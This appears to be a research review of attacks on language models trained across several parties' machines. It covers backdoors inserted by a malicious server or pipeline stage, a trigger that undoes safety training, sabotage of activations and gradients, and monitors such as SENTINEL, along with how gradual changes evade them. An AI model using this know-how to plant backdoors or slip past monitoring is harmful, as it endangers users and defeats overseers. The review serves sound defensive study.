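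Some of the defences don't carry over well either. ProtoGuard-SL and the Gradients Scrutinizer compare examples that have the same label. They could treat each next token as a label, but many tokens would occur only once or twice in a batch, leaving few examples to compare. SplitGuard could replace the correct next tokens with random ones. However, even a good language model often has low confidence in the correct next token, and SplitGuard gave more false alarms on image datasets where the model had lower confidence in the correct label.

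An attacker who targets generated text can still set a simple goal, such as making the model mention a certain company or ignore its safety training. Researchers have demonstrated both in federated learning, so the lack of classes hinders particular backdoor methods rather than backdoors in general.

### Each text becomes a sequence of vectors

The image classifiers in these experiments typically send one block of numbers per picture. A language model sends one vector per token, so with vectors of 4,096 numbers, a text of 128 tokens produces about 524,000 numbers. The activations in VILLAIN's original CIFAR-10 tests had 64 numbers. The larger output gives an attacker far more places to hide a trigger, and a server that inspects whole texts could easily miss it. For example, if the server averages the 128 vectors before looking for outliers, a shift of 1 in a single vector changes the average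 by less than 0.008.

The server could instead examine each vector separately, but untampered activations vary with the token, its position and the words before it, so the server would need to know what is normal in each context. SecureSplit and VFLIP avoid this problem because they work with activations of a fixed size for each record.

The order of the sequence also restricts the attacker. In a model that reads from left to right, a false vector at position 50 can affect only the predictions from position 50 onwards. If the trigger is in the activations, the attacker also has to be able to insert it again when someone uses the model. A client with its own text can avoid both problems by using a trigger made of ordinary words, which is another reason to expect such a client to choose data poisoning over activation tampering.

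### Evidence from federated fine-tuning

The closest published attacks on language models trained between clients and a server target federated learning, where the parties exchange updates to the whole model. In *Ghost in the Cloud*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied an attack in which one malicious participant tries to undo a model's safety training whenever a trigger appears. They first identified two defences that stop a simple version of this attack. One rejects updates that make the model worse at its tasks, and the other sends each uploaded model harmful requests and checks for harmful answers.

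Their attack evades the first defence by limiting how far the malicious training moves the weights, and the second by mixing in examples where the model refuses harmful requests that lack the trigger. On three language models with safety training, the attack succeeded 80% of the time and the defences detected it only 7% of the time. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses manipulated updates for sabotage.

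A split-learning client has less control than the participant in *Ghost in the Cloud*. It could train on the same mixture of examples, but it couldn't limit how much the server's layers changed or easily test the finished backdoor on the complete model. The server would also be harder to defend, because both defences need a complete model from each participant and a split-learning server never holds the client's layers. It would have to ask clients to help with the tests, as Pigeon-SL does, and some might be malicious.

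In the attack by Zhu and colleagues, as in Dullahan, the server waits until training is over to insert the backdoor. The clients train the model honestly on private questions and answers, and the server aggregates their updates as agreed. Meanwhile, it analyses some of the updates to find out which tokens the clients' data contained. It gives those tokens to another language model, which writes realistic questions and answers, some with a trigger and an advertisement. The server fine-tunes the final model on this text just before releasing it, so no later honest updates can weaken the backdoor.

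In one example, a medical assistant recommends a particular clinic when the user asks for a clinic and otherwise behaves normally. Because the trigger is ordinary text, anyone can supply it through a chat window.

The table compares sources of text for maliciously fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on a medical dataset. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rated the quality of answers to questions without the trigger.

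| Text used by the server | Attack success (%) | Answer quality without the trigger (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | – | 7.69 |
| Written by a language model from a general description | 93 | 4.67 |
| A different public medical dataset | 32 | 5.75 |
| The clients' real data | 95 | 7.47 |
| Reconstructed from the clients' updates | 95 | 7.41 |

With reconstructed text, the attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time in the reported Llama tests on medical, mental-health and legal questions. Each test set had only 100 examples, so differences of a few points mean little. On the medical dataset in the table, answers containing the advertisements scored 6.02, largely because DeepSeek-V3 marked them down for bias.

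In the image experiments, the server's own images usually came from the same collection as the client's. The failure of the public medical dataset in Zhu and colleagues' results suggests that an attack could be much less effective when the server has only similar data, at least if the attack is meant to leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

But a split-learning server may be able to reconstruct better text than the server in this experiment. Zhu and colleagues recovered an unordered set of tokens from updates that combined several training steps. A split-learning server receives a separate vector for every token, in order, and BiSR can turn those vectors into nearly complete texts. The server would then have to fine-tune its middle layers without the client's real first and last layers, perhaps by substituting the original weights. This is the main untested step, but BiSR's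 success on heavily fine-tuned clients gives some reason to think it would work.

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* provides direct evidence that someone who controls only a language model's middle layers can plant a backdoor. It describes an attack from a single intermediate stage of a pipeline.

### Known incidents

All the attacks described above are experiments by researchers. Liu and colleagues' accounts of poisoning and backdoors in split learning also describe experiments and mention no attack on a real system. The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Client–server systems for split fine-tuning are mostly research software, so there are few targets, and a victim would find it hard to notice a successful backdoor. A company whose model started recommending one clinic might suspect its training data long before the server that helped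 to train it.

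## What can one participant do to a language model trained across strangers' machines?

A participant that runs only a few middle layers can ruin a language model or plant a backdoor in it, and researchers have done both. Sabotage is usually easy to detect because the false activations that do the most harm look very different from correct ones. A backdoor is harder to detect because the attacker changes its own weights and then runs them correctly, and nobody appears to have tested a defence against this attack.

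In all these pipeline experiments, the attacker runs a stage in the middle of the model, where it sees neither the text nor the model's answers.

### Reversed signs and random gradients

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned language models of up to seven billion parameters, splitting each one across six machines. They tried two attacks from a malicious middle stage, neither of which requires any skill or preparation. In the first, the stage reversed the sign of every activation before sending it on. In the second, it sent back random numbers instead of the gradient.

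They measured the damage as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 40 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. The attack rate in the table appears to be the share of training iterations in which the stage tampered.

| Model and training text | No attack | Activations, rate 0.3 | Activations, rate 0.7 | Gradients, rate 0.3 | Gradients, rate 0.7 |
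|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 350M, Wikipedia | 29.8 | 24.8 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 2,128 |
| OPT 350M, scientific abstracts | 22.6 | 20.9 | 1,384 | 56.1 | 1,384 |
| OPT 350M, web pages | 41.4 | 38.3 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, Wikipedia | 40.1 | 56.4 | 2,504 | 25.5 | 788 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, scientific abstracts | 35.3 | 28.9 | 843 | 23.4 | 275 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, web pages | 53.4 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

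At a rate of 0.7, ten of the twelve attacks raised perplexity more than tenfold. At 0.3, the results were erratic. GPT-2's perplexity on web pages rose from 53 to 989 when the stage attacked activations, but in seven of the twelve cases the attacked model did better than the unattacked one.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the unattacked models had overfitted, meaning they had trained too long and learned their training text too closely. If so, the "no attack" column is a poor baseline for small differences, but it is still good enough to show that a rise from 40 to 2,504 is severe.

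The same attack can do much less damage in a different system. When Dolatabadi and colleagues reversed the signs of activations in their 128-machine pipeline, the loss rose only from 3.82 to 4.11, or from 46 to 61 in perplexity. They trained a model from scratch and had eight machines at each stage, so it's hard to say which difference mattered most.

### Repeating the previous stage's work

Lu and colleagues also proposed a check in which every stage repeats the previous stage's computation. Stage 3, for example, keeps a copy of stage 2's layers as well as its own.

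1. Stage 2 sends stage 3 its output, along with the input it received from stage 1.
2. Stage 3 runs that input through its copy of stage 2's layers and compares the result with stage 2's output.
3. Stage 1 also sends its output directly to stage 3, which checks that it matches the input that stage 2 reported.

Suppose stage 2 should multiply its input by 3. It receives 2 from stage 1 and should send 6, but sends −6 instead. If it reports its input truthfully, stage 3 will calculate 3 × 2 = 6 and detect the mismatch. Stage 2 could try to hide this by reporting an input of −2, which would make −6 correct, but the direct message from stage 1 would show that the input was 2.

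Lu and colleagues argue from logic that the check will always detect tampering in the same iteration. Their experiments test how well training recovers, not how often the check detects tampering. The argument holds for a single attacker, but not if stages 2 and 3 work together. Stage 2 could then send the same false output to stages 3 and 4. Stage 3 would ignore the mismatch and run its own layers correctly on the false value, and stage 4 would find nothing wrong.

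An alarm doesn't identify the attacker, either. If stage 3 reports an error, stage 2 may have tampered, stage 1 may have sent different values to stages 2 and 3, or stage 3 may be lying. Lu and colleagues rule out stage 1 by routing all messages through a trusted server, which leaves stages 2 and 3 as suspects. The server skips both for that iteration and sends stage 1's output straight to stage 4.

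Skipping stages worked surprisingly well. On scientific abstracts, GPT-2 under attack ended with a perplexity of 19 with this defence and 185 without it. With no attack, its perplexity was 35. Lu and colleagues think skipping layers reduced overfitting. But the rule also lets a malicious stage get an honest neighbour skipped by raising a false alarm.

The main drawback is that each middle machine has to store and run about twice as many layers, which is a serious problem in a system designed for machines with little memory. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that duplicating the work halves training speed, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second in their example.

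### Why honest machines disagree

Checking for an exact match is also difficult, because honest machines don't always get exactly the same answer. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Different graphics processors add long lists of numbers in different orders. According to *TAO* (2025), even repeated runs on the same processor can give slightly different outputs.

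One solution is to make the machines produce identical results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) does this by training at a higher precision than needed, rounding the intermediate results and sharing the rounding decisions between machines. The method exactly reproduced the training of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on three types of Nvidia processor.

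*Verde* (2025) introduces a library of operations that give identical results on different hardware. It also describes how to settle disputes between machines that have run the same training program, by re-running only a small segment of it. At least two machines must still run the whole program, so the total computation is at least double that of ordinary training, though less than ten times as much.

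*TAO* instead calculates how large the rounding differences could be for each operation and accepts any result within that range. This avoids false alarms without special hardware or software, but an attacker can still tamper within the range.

### A backdoor from one stage

Anyone watching the loss will notice sabotage. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, April 2026) describes a subtler attack, in which a participant tries to make the finished model answer dangerous requests whenever the prompt contains a trigger word and behave normally otherwise.

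The researchers divided Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, into four stages of four layers each and gave the attacker the second stage. The participants were fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance.

Most of the attack takes place before the shared training begins. Because the original model is public, the attacker can download all of it and train a private copy. It freezes every layer except those in its own stage, then trains that stage to give harmful answers when the trigger is present and safe ones when it isn't. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones gives a list of changes that produces the backdoor:

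Δ = θ_backdoored − θ_original

During the shared training, the attacker adds these changes to its own weights a little at a time. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, a company blog post about the same research, explains that the attacker can modify only these weights. Its activations change because the altered layers produce them, not because it edits them afterward. They therefore differ from those the protocol prescribes, even though the attacker runs its layers correctly.

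The researchers tested the model on dangerous requests and used another model, Llama Guard 3, to classify its answers as safe or unsafe. With the trigger, the share of safe answers fell from 80% to 6%. About 20 points of the 94% attack success rate would have occurred anyway, because ordinary fine-tuning on finance had already weakened the model's safety training. The attack barely affected the model's loss on financial conversations.

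Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model another round of safety training, but the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of the dangerous requests. This is worrying because extra safety training is the obvious precaution after fine-tuning a model with strangers.

Adding the changes gradually was important. When the attacker added them all at the start, validation loss rose sharply, and later safety training erased the backdoor. Timing may explain part of the difference, since a backdoor added at the start has to survive more ordinary fine-tuning.

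Since the trigger is a word, anyone who can type a prompt can use the backdoor. Unlike VILLAIN's attacker, this one doesn't have to take part after training.

The evidence comes from one small model, one fine-tuning dataset and one position in the pipeline. The researchers haven't yet tested the attack with LoRA. The attacker has to know the model's starting weights and which layers it will receive. Ersoy and colleagues say an attacker that doesn't know its layers in advance could prepare a separate set of changes for every possible stage.

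The first requirement is easy to meet when a group fine-tunes an open model, but much harder in runs like those of Pluralis, where an attacker would have no complete model on which to prepare the backdoor.

### How SENTINEL monitors a pipeline

SENTINEL, the defence by Dolatabadi and colleagues, looks for unusual messages without repeating the work that produced them. Every message between stages passes through a verifier, a machine the training organiser controls. SWARM, an existing framework for training over the internet, already uses trusted machines to relay messages, and these can serve as verifiers. Verifiers are cheap because they don't run any layers of the model. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that one would cost about $0.15 an hour on Amazon's cloud, compared with $1.21 for a machine that trains one stage of a four-billion-parameter model.

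For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average of the activations:

m_t = β m_{t−1} + (1 − β) h̄_t

Here h̄_t is the latest average across the machines running that stage, and β determines how slowly the running average changes. With β = 0.9, an old running average of 2 and a latest average of 3 give a new running average of 2.1. The verifier keeps a similar average for gradients.

Activations vary too much between texts for an average to replace them. SENTINEL instead uses the average as a reference point and measures how far each new message is from it in four ways:

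- the average absolute difference between the two
- the squared distance between them after rescaling both to the same mean and spread
- the share of positions where they have opposite signs
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares how the values are distributed along randomly chosen directions

To decide which distances are suspicious, the verifier computes the median and quartiles of the distances of recently accepted messages. The quartiles are the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters. The verifier flags a message if its distance differs from the median by more than k times the gap between the quartiles. Suppose the median distance is 0.50, the quartiles are 0.45 and 0.57, and k is 1.5. The gap is 0.12, so the verifier accepts distances between 0.32 and 0.68. It adjusts k during training to keep false alarms rare.

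A machine is normally banned after five violations, but a single enormous deviation is enough. Its violation count goes down after 100 clean steps. The verifier alerts later verifiers to a suspicious message so that they don't flag honest machines for passing on its effects. During the backward pass, it sends the affected machines its running average instead of the real gradient.

The method needs a period of honest training to learn what is normal. In the main experiments, only honest machines took part in the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that organisers usually start a run on their own machines anyway.

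### What it catches and what it misses

The table shows the final validation loss for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Without an attack, it was 3.82 with or without SENTINEL.

| Attack | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL | Attackers caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced with zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100 |
| Activations with signs reversed | 4.11 | 3.82 | 100 |
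| Noise added to activations | 3.89 | 3.83 | 92 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100 |
| Gradients replaced with subtle noise | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79 |
| Gradients with signs reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs reversed | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0 |

When undetected, the attack with all-zero activations left the model no better than random guessing. For Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, guessing uniformly at random gives a loss of ln(128,000), or 11.76. With SENTINEL, the same attack had no visible effect.

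SENTINEL never caught the reversed gradients, probably because gradients at any one position are positive for some texts and negative for others, so their running average is close to zero. If the average is 0.1, an honest gradient of 2 is 1.9 away from it and a reversed gradient of −2 is 2.1 away, which is almost the same distance. Activations often have averages far from zero, so reversing them is much easier to detect.

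Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that the attacks SENTINEL missed did little harm. This is true compared with the zeros, but a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means perplexity rose from about 46 to 54, which would matter to an organisation paying for a 40-day run.

Comparing messages with a running average worked far better than comparing them only with the latest average. In one test with old activations, the latest-average method caught all the attackers, but 77% of the machines it flagged were honest, and the loss rose to 6.25.

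Results were less consistent on larger models. On a four-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL caught 69% of the attackers and kept the loss within 0.05 of normal. On a 1.2-billion-parameter model, it caught every machine that sent old activations, but most of the machines it flagged were honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues say they did little tuning for the larger runs.

Another test used an attacker that knew how SENTINEL worked. It kept its own running average and sent messages close to that average, with a constant push towards a chosen target. SENTINEL caught every attacker of this kind. Without SENTINEL, the attack raised the loss to 7.78, so it was still a fairly obvious form of sabotage.

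### A gap in the convergence theorem

Dolatabadi and colleagues support these results with a three-step proof that attackers who escape detection can have only a limited effect on training.

1. Let τ be the detection threshold and γ the share of malicious machines at a stage. Let L be a limit on how quickly the distance measure can change when a message changes. An attacker that escapes detection can change its activation by at most τ / (L(1 + γ)).
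2. Later layers can amplify this change, by a factor of at most G. Averaging across the machines at the stage reduces it. The resulting error in the gradient for the stage's weights is at most ζ = γGτ / (L(1 + γ)).
3. After T training steps, the average squared size of the model's gradient is at most A/T + Bζ² + Cσ², where σ² is the ordinary noise from using random batches and A, B and C don't depend on T.

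A gradient of zero means the model has reached a stationary point, where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss. The term A/T shrinks as training continues, but the other two terms do not, so the model gets close to a stationary point without necessarily reaching it. A lower threshold brings it closer, and halving τ divides the attackers' term, Bζ², by four.

The proof's weak point is its first step. L limits how much the distance can rise when an attacker changes a message, so the proof shows that small enough changes will escape detection. The theorem requires that large changes be caught, which doesn't follow from this limit.

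Suppose the running average is 0, the honest gradient is 2 and the attacker sends −2. Both values are 2 away from the average, so no threshold on that distance can separate them, yet the attacker has changed the message by 4. The same attack would work if the honest gradient were 200 and the attacker sent −200. This closely resembles the reversed gradients that SENTINEL missed.

The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Across more than 75 combinations of attack and dataset, the attacks SENTINEL tended to miss did the least harm. This is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks the researchers tried.

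The theorem wouldn't rule out a backdoor even without this gap, because a model can be at a stationary point for ordinary text and still misbehave when its input contains a trigger that never appeared in training.

### How many attackers can a pipeline tolerate?

SENTINEL also assumes that fewer than half the machines at each stage are malicious. An organiser can't check this directly, but can assign machines to stages at random to make it harder for attackers to concentrate in one place. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that every stage will have an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the total number of attackers, b, satisfies

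b ≤ dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε))

where p is the number of stages and d is the number of machines at each stage. The first term is half of all the machines. The second is a safety margin for bad luck in the random assignment.

With 16 stages and an organiser who wants to be 95% sure (ε = 0.05), ln(p/ε) = ln(320) = 5.77. With eight machines per stage, the limit is 64 − 16√(4 × 5.77), or about −13. With 64 machines per stage, it is 512 − 16√(32 × 5.77), or about 294.

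| Machines per stage | Total machines | Attackers the bound allows | Share of all machines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | None (the bound is negative) | – |
| 12 | 192 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 256 | 19 | 7 |
| 32 | 512 | 102 | 20 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 294 | 29 |

A negative limit guarantees nothing, but the defence may still work. For instance, three attackers can never make up half of a stage with eight machines, however the machines are assigned. The limit is conservative because it adds up worst-case estimates for all the stages.

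With eight machines per stage, attackers could still make up at least half of a stage by chance. If each machine has a 25% chance of being malicious, as the proof would assume for 32 attackers among 128 machines, the probability of this is about 11% for a given stage and about 86% for at least one of 16 stages. The main experiments avoided the problem by placing exactly two attackers among the eight machines at each attacked stage.

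It could be serious if honest machines lost their majority at even one stage. When more than half the machines at a stage look suspicious, the verifier treats this as a natural change in the data and clears them all.

### Would SENTINEL notice a slow backdoor?

Neither research team reports testing SENTINEL against the backdoor from Ersoy and colleagues. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL to stop disruption, and they list backdoors among the threats it doesn't address. Gensyn argues that an attack that preserves the model's ordinary performance may defeat this type of monitoring altogether.

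SENTINEL would probably miss the backdoor. The finance conversations presumably didn't contain the trigger, so a verifier would check only how the altered layers respond to ordinary text. The model's loss on that text hardly changed. The layers' activations could still have shifted noticeably, but nobody appears to have measured this.

Gradual change is particularly hard to detect with a running average. Suppose only one machine runs a stage, β is 0.9, and the attacker shifts its activations by 0.01 at every step. The average follows the shift, and the gap between it and each new activation levels off at 0.1. After 1,000 steps the activations have moved by 10, but the gap is still 0.1. If a gap of that size is within the normal range, the verifier will never raise an alarm.

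Using several machines at a stage helps against an attacker that falsifies only its activations, because the honest machines should keep the average from shifting. But machines at the same stage also average their weight updates, so an attacker that alters its weights can spread part of the change to the honest machines. Their activations would then shift along with the attacker's, and the verifier would have no unaffected group for comparison.

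A robust averaging rule, used alongside SENTINEL, might reject or dilute the attacker's updates, especially if the attacker made them larger to compensate for the honest majority. The backdoor experiment didn't include several machines per stage, so it didn't test how well this would work.

### Replaying a sample of the work

Another way to catch the backdoor is to check the weights. An auditor who starts from the same weights as the attacker, and receives the same activations and gradients, can calculate what the attacker's weights should be after the next update. Any extra changes would show up as a difference between the calculated and actual weights. The duplicated layers that Lu and colleagues propose could also reveal the backdoor if stage 3 updates its copy of stage 2's layers independently. If stage 3 accepted new weights from stage 2 instead, it would copy the backdoor too.

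Auditing only a random sample of the work would take less computation than auditing all of it. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject sampling as a defence against sabotage because some attacks do their damage within a few iterations. A slow backdoor gives the auditor more chances to check a period in which the attacker tampered. If an auditor replays a random 10% of the training periods, its chance of checking at least one such period is 10% when the attacker tampers only once, but 88% when the attacker alters its weights in 20 different periods.

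*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* describes a system for checking participants in open pipelines. A validator copies a participant's weights, repeats part of its training and compares the activations. Participants don't know when they are being checked, so they can't behave well only during checks.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their length. A participant could therefore multiply its activations by ten and still get a perfect score. The validator also starts from the participant's own weights, so it won't detect a change the participant made before the audit began.

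Other recent systems audit an outside company that trains a model for a client. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and sets its tolerance by measuring how much honest runs differ. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the client repeats selected blocks of the computation inside secure hardware. Either approach might work for a single pipeline stage, but the auditor would need a tolerance low enough to detect each of the attacker's small changes.

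The best evidence that occasional audits can stop a backdoor comes from a small image classifier. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 trainers, half of them malicious, who took turns updating the whole model. Without audits, the backdoor succeeded 99.5% of the time. The researchers then audited 10% of the steps, assuming an audit would detect 90% of malicious updates, and made each trainer they caught less likely to get another turn. The success rate fell to 7.2%, and the audits added less than 3% to the computing time.

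Part of this success came from honest trainers, whose updates gradually overwrote the backdoor. In a pipeline with one machine per stage, nobody else trains the attacker's layers, so this overwriting would help much less. Replacing the attacker wouldn't be enough, because the new machine would inherit the attacker's weights. The organiser would have to restore a copy of those layers from before the tampering began, which means keeping old copies and working out when the attack started.
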